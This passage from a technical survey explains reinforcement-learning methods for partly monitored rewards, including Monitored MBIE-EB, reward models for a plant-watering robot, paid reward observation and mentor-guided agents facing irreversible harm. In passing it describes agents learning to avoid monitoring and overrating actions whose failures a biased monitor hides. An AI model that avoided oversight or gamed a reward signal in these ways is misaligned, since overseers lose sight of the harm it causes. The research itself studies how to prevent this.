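1 − e^(−b/m),

where b sets the confidence level. With b at 3, the bound is 0.26 after 10 attempts and 0.03 after 100, so the agent gradually gives up on rewards that never appear. A small bonus for rarely tried actions helps it reach unfamiliar parts of the problem.

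The version in the proof runs its observe episodes first. In the experiments, the number of observe episodes grows logarithmically with the number of episodes. With the published settings, nearly all of the first 1,460 episodes are observe episodes, but fewer than 400 of the next 8,500 are.

#### The guarantee

Let |S| be the number of joint states of the environment and monitor, |A| the number of joint actions, and H the maximum length of an episode. Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy's value is within ε of the minimax-optimal value on all but about

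|S||A|H / (ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ)

steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here ρ is the smallest chance, above zero, of seeing an environment reward. If one reward appears half the time, another appears 5% of the time and a third never appears, ρ is 0.05. The reward that never appears does not affect ρ because the minimax-optimal policy already assumes the worst about it.

This formula applies when 1/ρ is larger than |S|. Otherwise |S| replaces 1/ρ, because learning how the states change then takes more data than learning the rewards. Kazemipour and colleagues also show that a factor of 1/ρ is unavoidable for bandits. If each reward appears one time in twenty, any algorithm needs about twenty times as many attempts in the worst case.

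The bound is too large to predict how long training will take. With ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the factor 1/(ε³(1 − γ)⁵) alone is 10¹³. The bound also doesn't limit the harm the agent does while learning, since observe episodes are designed to make it try actions with unseen rewards.

#### Bottleneck and the other benchmarks

Kazemipour and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid called Bottleneck. The agent gets 1 for stopping at a treasure chest, 0.1 for stopping at gold, and −10 for reaching a snake. Several other cells also give −10, but the agent never sees those rewards. A button switches monitoring on or off, and each step with monitoring on gives −0.2. In the harder version, the agent sees the observable rewards only 5% of the time even when monitoring is on.

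Monitored MBIE-EB learned to avoid the hidden penalties and go to the chest in both versions. The comparison algorithm, Directed-E², repeatedly seeks out whatever it has tried least. It started with random reward estimates, never corrected those for the hidden cells, and kept visiting them. With pessimistic initial estimates, it eventually avoided those cells but still learned more slowly than Monitored MBIE-EB. When the researchers built knowledge of how the monitor worked into Monitored MBIE-EB, it needed 30% fewer steps in the 5% version.

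Removing parts of the algorithm confirmed why it needs both kinds of episode. Without pessimism, the agent kept visiting the hidden cells. With pessimism but no observe episodes, it succeeded when monitoring always revealed the visible rewards, but failed when monitoring revealed them only 5% of the time, because it gave up on them too soon.

Monitored MBIE-EB beat Directed-E² on 43 of 48 other benchmarks and performed about as well on the remaining five. These tasks have no permanently hidden rewards, so the results are evidence of efficient exploration but not of safe behaviour under hidden harm. Bottleneck does test hidden harm, but its hidden rewards are the worst possible, so the agent's pessimistic assumption is correct there. If a hidden cell had contained a reward of 10, the agent would still have avoided it.

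#### When hiding depends on the reward

The proof also requires the rewards the agent sees to be a fair sample, because the algorithm averages them and the proof treats that average as an unbiased estimate of the true mean. The theorem does not state this condition, but a definition in the paper's appendix requires that, for each action in each state, the rewards shown have the same mean as all the rewards. A monitor that never misreports a reward can still violate this condition by showing every good outcome and hiding every bad one.

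For example, if the records of failed quick fixes always disappear, the agent overrates the quick fix and chooses it. The pessimistic rule doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to actions whose rewards the agent has never seen.

The worst-case bounds for missing records avoid this mistake by assuming the worst about each missing reward, but they are nearly useless when only 5% of rewards are visible. With rewards between −3 and 1, they would leave an interval 3.8 wide for the quick fix's mean, when the two fixes differ by only 0.8. Monitored MBIE-EB can learn from the visible 5% because it assumes that the unseen rewards are similar.

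The algorithm can handle failures whose rewards are hidden if the agent observes the failures themselves. Suppose a broken machine is a separate state whose reward is never observed. The agent learns that 30% of quick fixes lead to this state and assumes that the state has the lowest possible reward. If that is −4 and γ is close to 1, the agent values a quick fix at about −0.2, which is correct. The designers have to know the lowest possible reward, though. If they set it at −1, the agent would value the quick fix at about 0.7.

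### Generalising to unmonitored situations

Monitored MBIE-EB counts visits to every state, which is impossible in large problems. Mohammedalamen and Bowling replaced the counts with neural networks. One network learns to predict environment rewards from the rewards the monitor shows. A second uses these predictions to learn the value of each action, so it can keep learning when the monitor shows no reward.

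They tested this with a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid. Watering a dry plant earns 1, overwatering loses 1 and spilling water on the floor loses 0.2. The task has more than 10¹⁸ states.

In one test, the robot could see the reward for a step by taking a penalty of 0.2. The robot with a reward model soon stopped monitoring and still watered the plants properly. When the researchers instead counted unseen rewards as 0, the robot learned to monitor every step, because watering a plant without monitoring seemed to earn nothing. In a task with mostly negative rewards, counting unseen rewards as 0 would presumably teach an agent to avoid monitoring.

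In another test, the monitor covered only the left half of the room. The robot watered plants about equally well on both sides, although it had never seen a reward on the right. The network succeeded because the two halves were alike. The problem is still formally unsolvable, since nothing the robot could observe proves that plants on the right need water.

When the researchers added cacti to the unmonitored half, the robot watered them about as often as the other plants, even though watering a cactus reduces the reward by 1. The robot could see that cacti looked different, but it had never observed a reward that depended on the difference.

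To make the robot more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. Training repeatedly draws ten of these models, selects the one or five that rate the policy worst, and improves the policy's average performance under those. If the models give different ratings to an unfamiliar plant, the policy tends to leave it alone. The researchers tested this with cacti in both halves of the room and several new kinds of plant in the unmonitored half. With a single reward model, the robot watered one new kind about four times per episode. The cautious policies watered that kind about 80% less often and ordinary plants 16% to 30% more often.

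This caution works only when the models disagree. If all 500 made the same mistake about cacti, taking the worst of ten would not reveal it. The cautious robot had also seen the penalty for watering cacti in the monitored half, so the test doesn't show whether it would have avoided watering them without that experience.

### Paying to see a reward

Sometimes an agent can pay to see any reward, for example by buying a medical test. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) studied a bandit in which observing a reward costs a fixed amount. Like the repair service's paid follow-up calls, this is a hard problem in partial monitoring, so worst-case regret over T rounds, including observation costs, is of order T^(2/3).

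The best strategy is to look in every round up to some point and then stop for good. If the learner doesn't look now, it will know no more in the next round and have fewer rounds left to use what it might learn. So if looking isn't worthwhile now, it won't be worthwhile later.

Deciding when to stop is harder, because a single look may have no value even when several would be very useful. Suppose the repair service has 1,000 jobs and thinks it equally likely that quick fixes never fail or that they fail 30% of the time. It can give up 0.1 in reward to learn immediately whether a particular quick fix will fail. A quick fix has an expected reward of 0.4 at first, so without looking the service would choose the careful fix, which earns 0.6. One success raises the expected reward of a quick fix only to 0.51, and one failure proves that the careful fix is better. Neither result changes the decision,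 so a service that judged each look separately would never look.

Ten looks would reduce total reward by 1, and using quick fixes for those ten jobs would reduce expected reward by another 2. There is a 51% chance that all ten fixes succeed, which would raise the quick fix's expected reward to 0.97. Switching to it would then gain about 0.37 on each of the remaining 990 jobs. The ten looks therefore add about 187 to expected reward before subtracting these losses.

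Krueger and colleagues' rule of thumb, which has no proven guarantee, takes such sequences into account. It estimates how many looks would be needed for the second-best arm to overtake the best, and keeps looking while the total penalty for those looks is below a set multiple of the expected loss from committing now. In small simulations with 10,000 rounds, it never quite beat the best alternative at any penalty size, but it was more reliable than the others as the penalty changed.

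In problems with changing states, some rewards are not worth observing, however small the penalty for observing them. Every chess game begins from the same position, so learning the value of being there can't improve a player's choices. Krueger and colleagues tried several rules that weigh the value of each reward observation against its penalty, but no rule was best in every task. In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) relate the problem to Bayes-adaptive decision processes, which treat the agent's beliefs as part of the state. A planner can then account for what the agent would learn from each observation.

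Krueger and colleagues assume that the reward appears immediately and that the agent can accept a penalty to see the reward for its current action, but not for any other. Accepting the penalty doesn't help if a repair will fail in 90 days and no test can reveal this in advance.

### Asking for help before an irreversible action

When an agent asks to see a reward, it learns about an action only after taking it, which is too late if the harm is permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Trial and error can't solve this, so the agent is allowed to ask a mentor, who demonstrates what to do in the current situation.

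An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), covers agents that only have to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances of getting through each round safely. It never sees these probabilities and learns only from the answers of a mentor it can ask for help. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The aim is for this regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of rounds.

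Both papers assume local generalization, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Using the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x changes the chance of safety by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

#### Why similarity is not enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, even with local generalization, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of rounds will, in some cases, almost certainly cause a catastrophe. In their proof, they divide situations into many small sections and choose the safe action in each one independently, so the agent can't use advice about one section in another. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but the agent keeps returning to the same sections, so the risk accumulates.

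For example, suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of those. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor is always safe.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. A class is simple enough if it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner with full feedback. A finite VC dimension, a weaker limit on complexity, is enough if new situations are random enough that an adversary cannot choose them exactly.

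#### How the agent decides when to ask

The algorithm in the 2025 paper asks the mentor for help on a random share of steps and uses the answers to predict what the mentor would do. Before acting on a prediction, it finds the most similar situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose the predicted action. If that situation is further from the current one than a threshold, the algorithm asks again and does what the mentor does.

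The random questions limit how often the predictions are wrong, and the threshold limits the harm from each mistake. Suppose n numbers describe each situation and the agent acts for T steps. The algorithm asks about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) random questions and sets the threshold at T^(−1/(n+1)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, it makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes, each of which adds at most L × T^(−1/(n+1)) to the risk. The total added risk is therefore at most about

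L × T^(−1/(2n+2)),

which approaches zero as T grows.

The 2025 paper extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. An agent can earn less than the mentor because it chooses worse actions in the states it reaches, or because its earlier actions led it to worse states. Plaut and colleagues prove that the total loss from both causes is at most T + 1 times the bound on added risk, if similar situations also earn similar rewards when the agent follows the same advice. A variant of the proof removes this condition on rewards. The bound on total loss is of order L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the average loss per step approaches zero as T grows. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about all of them.

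#### What the guarantee leaves open

Because the agent never sees a reward, it has no reward signal to hack. Its behaviour satisfies the bound for every reward function that meets the assumptions, including one that counts harms nobody has measured. But the bound only compares the agent with the mentor. If the mentor uses quick fixes because customers never report failures, the agent will learn to use them too.

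The agent must also measure similarity correctly. Suppose quick fixes are safe on new machines but not on old ones, and the agent's description of a fault omits the machine's age. An old machine then looks like a new one, and the agent follows the mentor's advice for new machines without asking. Plaut and colleagues compare the need to measure similarity correctly to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which does not exist.

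The number of questions grows quickly with the number of features that describe each situation. Ignoring constants, an agent that acts for a million steps asks a question on about 3% of them with one feature and about 53% with ten. With ten features, it would need about 10⁴⁴ steps to bring the share down to 1%. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of existing examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

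The following table compares the methods.

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored MBIE-EB | Countable visits to each state; truthful monitor that shows a fair sample; known lowest reward | Near minimax-optimal on all but a limited number of steps | Risky exploration; good options forgone |
| Learned reward model | Unmonitored situations resemble monitored ones | None | Errors where the resemblance fails |
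| Paying for rewards | Reward visible at once for a fixed price | Regret of order T^(2/3) is achievable in bandits; none for the rules of thumb | The price of each look |
| Asking a mentor, to avoid catastrophe | Similar situations need similar actions; learnable mentor policy | Added risk compared with the mentor approaches zero | Many questions |
| Asking a mentor, to earn reward | The same, with irreversible changes of state | Average loss compared with the mentor approaches zero | Many questions; the mentor's mistakes |
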